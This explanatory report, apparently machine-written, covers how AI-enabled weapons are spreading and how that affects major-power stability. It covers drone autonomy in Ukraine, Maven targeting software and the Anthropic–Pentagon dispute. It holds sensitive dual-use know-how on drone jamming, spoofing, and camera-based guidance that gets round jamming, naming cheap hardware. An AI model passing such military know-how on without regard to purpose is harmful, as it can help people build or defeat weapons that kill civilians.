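# The Spread of AI-Enabled Weapons and Its Effect on Stability Between Major Powers

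## What AI-enabled weapons, deterrence and stability are

AI-enabled weapons are weapons that use artificial intelligence to navigate, recognise or select targets, or coordinate with one another, whether or not a person approves each strike. They include small attack drones that keep flying at a target after jamming cuts their radio link, and groups of aircraft controlled by a single operator. Russia and Ukraine use them in their war, and other major powers are buying or developing their own.

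Researchers and officials disagree about how the spread of these weapons will affect relations between the major powers. Some expect it to make war more likely because rivals would arm faster, leaders would have less time to decide, nuclear forces would become easier to find, and a machine's error could do more damage before anyone caught it. Others think large numbers of cheap weapons will prevent invasion by making it look hopeless.

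Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, trace automation in weapons to 1916, when John Hays Hammond Jr. invented a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the same principle would guide torpedoes (*The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). In Vietnam, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had identified as targets. Engineers wrote the rules for most such systems in advance. Machine learning, the method behind most recent AI, instead finds patterns in example data, which lets a cheap camera and a small processor pick out a vehicle in video.

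### One strike, step by step

Suppose a unit wants to hit a column of supply trucks. A sensor first picks up movement on a road (detection). Someone, or some program, works out that the moving objects are enemy trucks (identification). One truck becomes the target out of everything within reach (selection). A person with authority orders the strike (approval), and the weapon flies to the truck and hits it (engagement). Military writers call this sequence the kill chain.

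People still do most of this work. A typical Russian or Ukrainian drone mission involves a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who makes the final decision, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper counts three to six people for one small drone hitting one target.

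AI can be used at every step. At detection, Ukraine's Delta software combines drone video, commercial satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. At identification, automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande. At selection, software can rank the candidate targets, or the weapon's own computer can choose among them. A designer can leave approval to a person, reduce that person's role to a veto, or remove the step. At engagement, AI usually provides terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the weapon through the last part of its flight. This matters because most drones depend on a continuous radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can break.

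Individual strikes in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, relied on both human operators and AI. Operators picked the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the drones' onboard AI could also correct their flight after they lost the pilot's signal, and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

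### Three categories and four cases

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons. An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human commander and is not itself a weapon.

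"AI-enabled" describes the technology inside a weapon, while "autonomous" describes which steps of a strike its users have handed over to it, so a weapon can be one without the other. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun in the fleet since the 1980s, defends warships by detecting and firing at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could. In automatic mode, nobody approves each shot, so the gun is an autonomous weapon system. A sailor can still stop it, which puts it in the subclass that the Department of Defense calls operator-supervised. The Department exempts such guns from its special senior review when they protect crewed ships from sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, not people. Whether the gun is also AI-enabled depends on how broadly AI is defined, since its basic design is decades older than today's machine learning.

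A drone that locks on to a target its operator chose, by contrast, is AI-enabled but not autonomous. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a one-way attack drone (an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it hits its target), could pursue a chosen target after losing contact with the operator. The software may be sophisticated and the last seconds of flight entirely automatic, but a person selected the target, so the Department calls this kind of weapon semi-autonomous.

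An operator can also choose an area and a type of target, such as enemy radars, and send a drone to find and attack one. Israel's Harpy could do this in the early 1990s. Under the American definitions, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A type of tank, or radars in general, does not count as such a group, so the Harpy is autonomous even though it has little intelligence. Bondar and Mande use a far more demanding standard when they write that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. They mean a machine that is given a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and works out how to strike it. They think Russia's V2U drone comes closest.

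Software that ranks targets is the hardest of the four to classify. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between the decision to begin a military operation, the targeting process during it and the use of a particular weapon. Ranking software belongs to the targeting process and is decision support, because people review its output and pass targets to weapon operators. Bondar and Mande object to this boundary, arguing that the lethal choice is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. They would classify any agent, whether in a munition or a command network, as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

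The disagreement over definitions is narrower than it looks. Even the broader definition excludes a program that only ranks targets for a commander, but it includes one that assigns drones to targets and launches them. Systems are harder to classify when a commander formally approves each target but has little time or inclination to question the list. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Where it is strong, even required approval can do very little to check the program's choices.

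### Why autonomy is a matter of degree

Specialists often describe human involvement in relation to a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack.

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous, depending on how its crew uses it. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, gives the example of a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security reports that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether the drone attacks, so users were running a potentially autonomous weapon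 as a semi-autonomous one. Outside observers, including a rival's intelligence service, cannot tell which mode a drone is in by looking at its airframe.

A weapon's autonomy also depends on how long and how widely it searches. Searching one field for ten minutes leaves much less to the machine than searching a province for a day, though a drone doing either may fit the definition of autonomous. The degree of autonomy can also change in mid-flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm that a brigade sends against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter to find cover before it arrives. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice of target still covers what the swarm does.

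In such cases, current American policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than applying a rule about whether a human is in the loop. American diplomats explained in 2016 that their government deliberately left the phrase open because the right level varies with circumstances. Before the policy was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that it neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Other governments have not agreed on a definition either. In treaty talks, they have argued over whether "select" already includes "identify" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

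### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 these differences became part of a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied its models to the Department under terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department insisted on "any lawful use".

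Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defined fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He contrasted them with the "partially autonomous" weapons used in Ukraine, which he called vital to the defence of democracy. He objected to fully autonomous weapons for now because today's frontier models are not reliable enough and proper safeguards do not yet exist.

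The Pentagon uses the term "autonomous weapon system" and has no category called "fully autonomous". Its term also covers weapons that a human supervises and can stop, so it includes the warship's gun, which arguably does not count under Amodei's wording. Hours before Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied, in a post quoted by Common Dreams, that the Department wanted "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". But even a Harpy needs someone to activate it and choose where it searches, which could count as human involvement. On that reading, the denial left room for weapons that the Department's directive classes as autonomous. The demand for any lawful use also left room for them, because the directive allows such weapons once senior officials approve them.

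Horowitz and Kahn conclude that the rupture depended "in part" on the two definitions. That qualification is fair, because better wording would not have settled who decides what the military may do with a product it has bought. They also doubt that large language models such as Claude have an obvious use aboard an autonomous weapon, where the computing has to be narrow and easy to test.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military contracts. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that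 overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. In June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

### Two kinds of spread

"Spread" can mean that new owners acquire a weapon or that existing owners acquire more of it. Libya is an example of new ownership. In 2021 United Nations investigators reported that Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating rivals. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. The Pentagon's current drive to buy drones across all its services is an example of growth inside an existing arsenal. Such growth can also happen without any purchases, because new software can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. New owners increase the number of governments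 and armed groups that can start or widen a war. Growth among the major powers bears more directly on whether they fight each other, and the useful terms for discussing this come from nuclear strategy.

### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means discouraging an attack. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack would fail. For example, an island state might fill the surrounding sea with armed drones so that an invader expects to lose its fleet on the way. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in return, as when a country that could not stop an invasion promises to destroy the invader's oil refineries.

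Between nuclear powers, deterrence by punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine provides this capability if the enemy cannot find it, because it can survive an attack that destroys bases on land. Attacking an opponent's nuclear forces to prevent or limit retaliation is called counterforce.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want. Horowitz, who gives a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that a stable relationship can still end in war if one side deliberately goes to war over a core interest. The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to this condition when each knew the other could retaliate after any first strike. Horowitz also concedes that the idea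 is clearer in the abstract than in particular cases, which is one reason analysts can disagree about the same weapon's effect.

Stability between major powers has two parts. Crisis stability is weak when a country could gain by striking first in a crisis. If each side's drones could destroy the other's missile launchers on the ground, for example, whichever side waits may lose the means to respond. Arms-race stability is weak when rivals feel pressure to build more or riskier weapons in peacetime, as when one country's order for ten thousand attack drones leads its neighbour to order twenty thousand. A single purchase can strengthen one and weaken the other. Drones that make a coast very hard to invade, for instance, may remove the advantage of attacking first but still start an arms race.

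Structural instability is pressure towards war or arms racing that comes from the weapons and how forces are arranged, not from a wish for war. Two governments that want peace would still face this pressure if each kept its bombers at a few exposed airfields within minutes of the other's drones. In a crisis, each would have reason to fear that the other was about to strike.

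## Which AI-enabled weapons are spreading fastest

There is no reliable public count of AI-enabled weapons. Armies announce how many drones they launch and how many targets they hit, but seldom say how many of those drones had software that could recognise a target, or whether that software was used in the attack. Any ranking therefore depends on what is counted. Small attack drones are far ahead in units built. The weapons with the most owners are those a poor army can buy or copy, which are usually small drones too. Drones carry out most strikes in Ukraine, whereas the best-documented AI in the American campaign against Iran in 2026 was software that helped officers plan attacks by bombers, fighters and missiles. A few Russian weapon models are the most autonomous, but nobody outside Russia knows how many exist.

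### What the drone figures count

In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, said drones carried out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes both drones that a pilot steers to the target by video and drones that find the target themselves, so it doesn't measure how many used AI.

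It is hard to tell from such figures how fast drones in general have spread, let alone AI-enabled ones. In December 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said drones carried out about 60% of frontline strikes (Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025)). Seven weeks later President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said they accounted for over 80% of strikes on enemy targets (Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* (2026)). The two men were more likely counting different things than describing a drop in the share of all other weapons from about 40% to under 20% in seven weeks.

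Fedorov's earlier figures had yet another basis. In June he credited drones with over 90% of enemy losses (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*), and by August the figure in circulation was about 95% of Russian losses along the front (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*). The Kyiv Independent (2026) attributes around 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones. The 60, 80, 90 and 95% figures can't be read as a growth trend because they measure different things. Strikes include misses, losses can be equipment or soldiers, and casualties are only people.

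Counts of targets hit are a better measure because the unit stays roughly the same. Ukraine claims 819,737 drone strikes on Russian targets in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026), and Fedorov claimed more than 800,000 between January and 22 June 2026. The claimed daily rate therefore roughly doubled, from about 2,250 to about 4,600.

The people who supply these numbers benefit from high ones. Ukrainian drone units earn points for kills, which gives crews some reason to hit a wrecked truck again. Fedorov gave his 95% figure while calling for an "Army of Robots", for which he wants tens of thousands of machines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*). The doubling is probably real, since Ukraine publishes such totals regularly and on much the same basis, but the exact totals are less trustworthy.

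There are judgements about autonomy itself but hardly any statistics. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes that both armies in the Ukraine war have fielded semi-autonomous drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves to them. She thinks fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that it is plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will operate together within a few years (McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*).

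### How jamming pushes decisions onto the drone

Most drones need two radio signals, one from the pilot and one from navigation satellites. A jammer drowns them out by transmitting on the same frequencies. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the pilot's signal to a song. The crude way to jam it is to play something else through a bigger speaker. A subtler way is to add a second rapper at the same speed, so that the listener can follow neither. In spoofing, the defender sends the drone a false signal that it accepts as real. For a time, Secret's unit could impersonate a drone's operator and order the drone to reconnect. The drone dropped its real link, failed to find another and fell.

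When jammed, some drones are programmed to keep flying, and others to turn back towards the last place where they had a good signal. Secret's soldiers learned to exploit the second response by switching their jammer on and off. The drone retreated, recovered its signal, advanced and retreated again until it ran out of fuel.

Designers can protect a drone against jamming in three ways. The first is to replace its radio with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, has reported that Russian forces have fitted such cables to the Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. A cable cannot be jammed from a distance, but it adds weight and limits the drone's range. The second is to pass the radio signal along a chain of relay drones, which keeps a pilot in control as long as enough relays survive. The third is to give the drone software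 that can finish the attack without a pilot.

The simplest form of this software is terminal guidance. The operator picks an object on the screen, and the drone's computer keeps that object in the centre of the picture and steers towards it. A jammer mounted on a tank protects mainly against the last stretch of the approach, which is too late to stop a drone that has already locked on.

A camera can replace satellite navigation as well. An onboard computer compares the ground below with stored pictures to work out the weapon's position. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Ukraine's Molfar Intelligence Institute, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this technique in the 1980s. The equipment has since become smaller and cheaper. The guidance unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms and runs on an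 Intel processor from the 1980s. Russia's newer Susanin module needs only a computer of the Raspberry Pi 4 class, about as big as a credit card. Such a computer costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Molfar found Susanin in use on the Molniya and on the Geran-4 and Geran-5, the jet-powered members of a family of long-range attack drones that Russia developed from Iran's Shahed.

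Each of these fixes moves the weak point earlier in the flight. If a drone can navigate without satellites and track a target without a pilot but can't choose the target itself, a defender can still defeat it by cutting its link to the operator before the target is chosen. Stronger off-the-shelf computers, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can already detect and classify objects in video, so the operator only has to confirm the choice. Molfar argues that removing the operator altogether now requires no new hardware or software. It adds that a force with enough cheap drones can tolerate an error rate of 25%.

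That last point is truer in some places than in others. Near the front, a drone that picks the wrong vehicle may kill soldiers on its own side, but an attacker who does not mind killing civilians loses almost nothing if a drone makes a mistake over an enemy city. This would explain why the clearest reports of drones choosing their own targets come from attacks far behind the front, where jamming is heavy and the attacker has no troops to protect. Autonomy also lets a long-range drone hunt moving targets, which otherwise requires a satellite link or a long chain of relays.

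"Any advantage you get is temporary," Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Laichter and Moroziuk. Defenders can still shoot drones down, and they can use smoke, camouflage and decoys against those that rely on a camera. But if defenders improve only their jamming, attackers have another reason to remove the radio from their drones.

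### Small drones with terminal guidance

Most small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's nose. Syrskyi, who commands Ukraine's army, said that in late 2025 Russia and Ukraine were each using 4,000 to 5,000 of them a day, and that Russia was aiming for 500,000 a month for its frontline units, more than three times what either side was then using. He was arguing for faster development of Ukraine's own drones, so he had some reason to stress the Russian target.

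Terminal guidance matters mainly for drones that crash into their targets, and these account for only some drone hits. Ukrainian drones hit 66,500 targets in September 2025, including 39,200 hit by one-way drones, according to Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September*. Drones that drop bombs and fly home presumably hit the other two-fifths. The total rose by 15.8% to 77,000 in October and averaged about 140,000 a month in the first half of 2026.

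The number of these drones that carried AI is unknown. Bondar and Mande's finding that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine suggests that more than a token share did, though recognition software can also run on an operator's tablet. Wreckage provides stronger evidence, but only about individual drones. Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin module in the remains of a Russian drone that had killed three people, with its object-recognition software unencrypted and readable (Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). This shows that the drone could recognise objects, but it is weaker evidence that the drone made the final choice of target, because the same module can also highlight targets for a pilot.

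Russia's output of suitable airframes is still growing. A Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska reports that the Molniya-13, a version with a larger warhead, is becoming mass-produced and appearing along more of the front. Outside this war, Turkey's Kargu is the best-known example. Its maker, STM, advertises that an operator can fly it manually or let it find and strike targets autonomously, according to Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*. Because this is a sales claim, it is better evidence of what customers want than of how they use the drone.

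### Long-range attack drones and the strikes on Kyiv

Russia's use of jet-powered drones has grown faster than the use of any other weapon here with a published figure. Russia launched five times as many in July 2026 as in June, and over 2,800 in August, according to Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat, quoted by the Institute for the Study of War (2026). August was also the first month in which Russia used them regularly in its daily attacks. Rannou (2026) reports in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* that 52 of the 77 drones Russia sent on the night of 2 December were jet-powered. The Ukrainian Air Force has reason to emphasise the threat, because Ukraine depends on foreign governments for air-defence missiles. But aircraft entering defended airspace are easier to count than hits on Russian troops, so these figures are probably among the more reliable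 ones.

U.S. forces have also begun using cheap one-way drones, first flying them in combat at the start of the Iran campaign in February 2026 (Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*). LUCAS, the model they used, appears alongside the B-2 bomber and the F-35 fighter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). Its debut is evidence that one-way drones are spreading, but it doesn't by itself show that autonomy is, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates without AI.

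The sequence of jamming and response is unusually visible over Kyiv. Russia steered some long-range drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service, until its owner SpaceX blocked unauthorised terminals in February 2026. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia then turned to mesh networks, in which radios on many drones pass a signal from one to the next. Michael Bohnert, an engineer and defence researcher at RAND, likened these networks to several bucket brigades side by side, where a bucket can change lines if someone drops out. Footage that Russia released on 29 September shows a Geran-5 drone hitting a business centre in Kyiv. A second drone circled almost three kilometres above, relaying the pilot's commands and filming the result.

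Ukraine responded with more jamming. By December, one set of transmitters around Kyiv was blocking satellite navigation and another was breaking the drones' radio links to their pilots, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises the president on defence technology. On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs in daylight, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy (NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026)). Beskrestnov said the drones struck more or less anywhere because they had been cut off from their pilots and were selecting targets with onboard systems. The next day, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential district and killed at least four people.

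Analysts and Ukrainian officials gave the Financial Times a similar account of increasing use of AI target detection to get round the jammers, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report. Beskrestnov explained that the software normally keeps a jammed drone searching for a target while it has fuel, but another setting makes it strike wherever it is. Only the first behaviour is target selection in any useful sense, because the second is just a strike triggered automatically when the link fails.

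It is therefore uncertain how much of the attack was autonomous. Several of the news reports, including *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, rely on the same posts by Beskrestnov. Drones that had lost their way could also produce a scattered pattern of hits. The claim of autonomy is still credible, because Molfar documented the guidance hardware and Russia kept flying drones over a city where it could no longer rely on radio control. Ivan Luzghin, an analyst whom Kryzhanivska quotes, thinks Russia was testing its camera guidance. He counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in 48 hours of daylight attacks, and suggests that Russia studies residents' videos to see what it hit. He is inferring Russia's motives, though daylight does suit camera guidance.

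Russia probably used some autonomous weapon systems over Kyiv in December, though nobody has established how many. Autonomy seems to have served as a fallback. The same Geran can start its flight under a pilot's control and become autonomous when a Ukrainian jammer breaks the link, so whether it arrives piloted or autonomous depends partly on the defender's equipment.

### Interceptor drones

The rise of jet-powered attack drones creates demand for interceptors, small drones that fly into other drones or explode beside them. Interceptors usually chase their target and hit it from behind, which is difficult when the target is faster. In December, Ukraine announced that an AI-guided interceptor had destroyed a Geran-5 head-on (Laichter (2026), in *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*).

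An interceptor that meets its target head-on doesn't have to catch up with it, but has very little time to aim. If the attacker flies at 500 kilometres an hour and the interceptor at 300, they approach each other at about 220 metres a second. A delay of a fifth of a second in the pilot's video then puts the target 44 metres from where it appears to be. Onboard software avoids most of that delay. Recognising targets is also easier in the air than on the ground, since a drone against the sky has less clutter around it than a truck in a village.

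The announcement is evidence that the method can work in combat, but it comes from the side that built or bought the interceptor, and one success is little evidence of how many AI-guided interceptors are in service. Russia's rapid shift to jets gives Ukraine a strong reason to produce interceptors in quantity, so growth may be quick even though it is poorly documented.

### Maven, Delta and other software that finds targets

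AI decision-support systems can spread faster than drones, because giving an officer an account takes less time than building a drone. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to search hours of drone video for militants' hideouts. A contract in May 2024 allowed the Pentagon to extend it to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that about 50,000 people were using it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

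The jump coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven first combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders could then ask for a list of targets of one type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. For a chosen target, Maven identified the unit best placed to attack it and proposed a route and a munition. After the strike, it could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

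American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS estimated that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks (Al-Monitor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop).

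Public evidence does not show how many of the 13,000 strikes depended on Maven. The United States could already run large air campaigns, and officials have not published an estimate of how many targets it would have hit without the software. *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to give examples of what Maven had contributed in Iran and offered usage figures instead. Classified use rose by 89% from one month to the next. The daily peak in tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425% to about 20 billion, which implies a very low starting point. Tokens measure only how much text the system handled, and that text could have been target lists or meeting summaries.

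The user count has similar weaknesses. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, so some of the growth is people moving from one program to another. Many users also have nothing to do with choosing targets. Mazol gave the figure while asking Congress to fund secure data centres for military AI, and a doubling of demand strengthens that request. Even if the count is heavily discounted, Maven went from thousands of planned users to a large part of the American military's planning staff in little more than two years. The Pentagon has since ordered that it be converted from an experiment into a permanent programme.

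A high rate of strikes is also a poor measure of military success. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, complained that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" in Iran. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

Delta plays a similar role in Ukraine's army. Units share one map, so one crew can find a vehicle and another can attack it. AI helps pick out military equipment in the video. Delta can increase the number of strikes without any change to the drones because it shortens the wait between finding a target and telling someone who can reach it. That wait matters a great deal because the army flew over 304,000 drone missions in one month of 2025, and staff cannot watch all the resulting video closely.

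Ukrainian forces also use Palantir's products to analyse intelligence and plan operations. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the arrangement as an exchange in which Ukraine gets faster development and its partners get to train their models on data from a real war. The British army and Israel are also Palantir customers. Israel has its own targeting systems as well, Lavender and Gospel, and Carrer and colleagues write that human oversight of them often amounts to rubber-stamping that takes seconds. Several militaries already use this kind of software, but outsiders can count only the users that governments choose to announce.

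### Ground vehicles, boats and jets that fly with pilots

Ukraine's use of ground robots is growing from a small base. Their missions nearly doubled in September 2025, hromadske (2025) reported, and in November they completed nearly 2,000 tasks, fewer than one for every 150 drone flights. The robots carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, lay or clear mines and sometimes hold a position with a machine gun. Operators drive most of them by remote control. AI can help them follow a track or keep moving when the link drops, but obstacles such as ditches and fallen trees make driving harder to automate than flying. Fedorov's figure of tens of thousands of robots, at $10,000 to $20,000 each, is a goal rather than a count of machines already working at the front.

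Uncrewed boats have had a larger effect than their numbers suggest. In early 2024 Ukraine used explosive-laden boats to sink several Russian warships in the Black Sea. Crews steered them over satellite links, watching video until impact. AI can keep such a boat on course, avoid obstacles and keep tracking a ship in the final approach if the link fails. Production figures would rank boats low even if every one carried advanced software, because a navy has far fewer targets than an army and so needs far fewer boats than an army needs FPV drones.

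Jet drones that fly with crewed fighters are at an earlier stage. A pilot would assign a task, such as scouting ahead or carrying extra missiles, and the drone would fly itself. The first two American prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025, and China displayed several designs at a parade that September. These aircraft may need more autonomy than any weapon used in Ukraine, since a fighter pilot cannot steer a second jet by hand. They also cost millions of dollars each and have to fly safely beside crewed aircraft, which slows testing and purchasing.

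### Swarms are still mostly demonstrations

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. If two of them see the same truck, one attacks it and the other looks for another target. If one is lost, the rest divide up its work. Fifty drones launched at once are not a swarm if each follows its own route. Linking drones by radio, as Russia does over Kyiv, does not make them a swarm either if a pilot still directs the attack.

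Claims that drone swarms have been used in combat often turn out to be exaggerated. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an unnamed source in Russia's arms industry told the state news agency TASS that the army had combat-tested AI that lets one operator control several FPV drones. The source said the operator switches from one drone to another while the rest fly on autopilot. This would save labour, which is valuable to an army short of pilots, but the drones would not be making decisions together. The source also has an obvious interest in making the product sound advanced.

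The Council on Foreign Relations published a picture of American soldiers preparing a swarm flight at Fort Bragg in September 2026, during an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. An exercise can show that the software works when the organisers choose the time, the airspace and the amount of jamming, but an enemy would choose different conditions. Jamming can disrupt the messages that drones in a swarm exchange to coordinate, while a single drone with terminal guidance doesn't need those messages. This is one reason to expect swarms to spread more slowly than individually autonomous drones, which jamming encourages militaries to adopt.

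### A ranking

Decision-support software is spreading fastest by number of users, but it is not a weapon. We are fairly confident that its use is growing, but have low confidence in estimates of the share of its users who choose targets. The table ranks the weapons by how many AI-enabled units are probably entering use.

| Place | Weapon | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small drones with terminal guidance | Enormous production, cheap computers | Moderate |
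| 2 | Long-range one-way attack drones | Steepest measured growth, AI guidance on current Russian models | Moderate |
| 3 | Interceptor drones | Strong demand, early success with AI guidance | Low |
| 4 | Ground vehicles | Fast growth from a small base, mostly under remote control | Low |
| 5 | Uncrewed boats | Proven in war but needed in smaller numbers | Low |
| 6 | Jet drones that fly with crewed aircraft | Costly and at an early stage | Moderate |

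Whether small drones or long-range drones rank first depends on the share of small drones that carry AI, which is unknown. At the rates Syrskyi gave for late 2025, each army used 120,000 to 150,000 FPV drones a month. Russia launched 2,800 jet-powered drones in August 2026. If even 3% of one army's FPV drones had terminal guidance, they would outnumber those jet-powered drones. The share seems likely to exceed 3%, given how cheap the computers are and how heavily both sides jam, so small drones come first here despite the poor data. Long-range drones would rank first by percentage growth, and probably also by how often a weapon chooses its own target.

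The lower rankings could change quickly. A few months of large orders would move interceptors ahead of the long-range drones they are used against, and much of the public evidence about interceptors comes from one country at war. The most useful missing figure is the share of the drones recovered by each side from the battlefield that have an onboard computer able to recognise a target.

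## How the weapons reach new states and armed groups

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons. By mid-November 2026 it held 6,377 records, nine of which listed Nvidia as the maker, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026). Mitch Jackson, an American lawyer, warns that the records list parts rather than count weapons, so they can't be used to work out what share of Russia's drones can recognise a target. They do show the source of the onboard computers, which Russia did not have to develop because Nvidia already makes them for factories, schools and robotics firms.

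### Parts, software and copies

Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin module in two small Russian attack drones, a version of the Shahed and a new air-launched missile, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). The module costs a few hundred dollars. In a statement quoted by DroneXL (2026), Nvidia calls the modules "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups". Cameras, motors and batteries are even easier to get. Chinese drones make up over 80% of the world's commercial market, and the factories that supply hobbyists and farmers can also supply an army.

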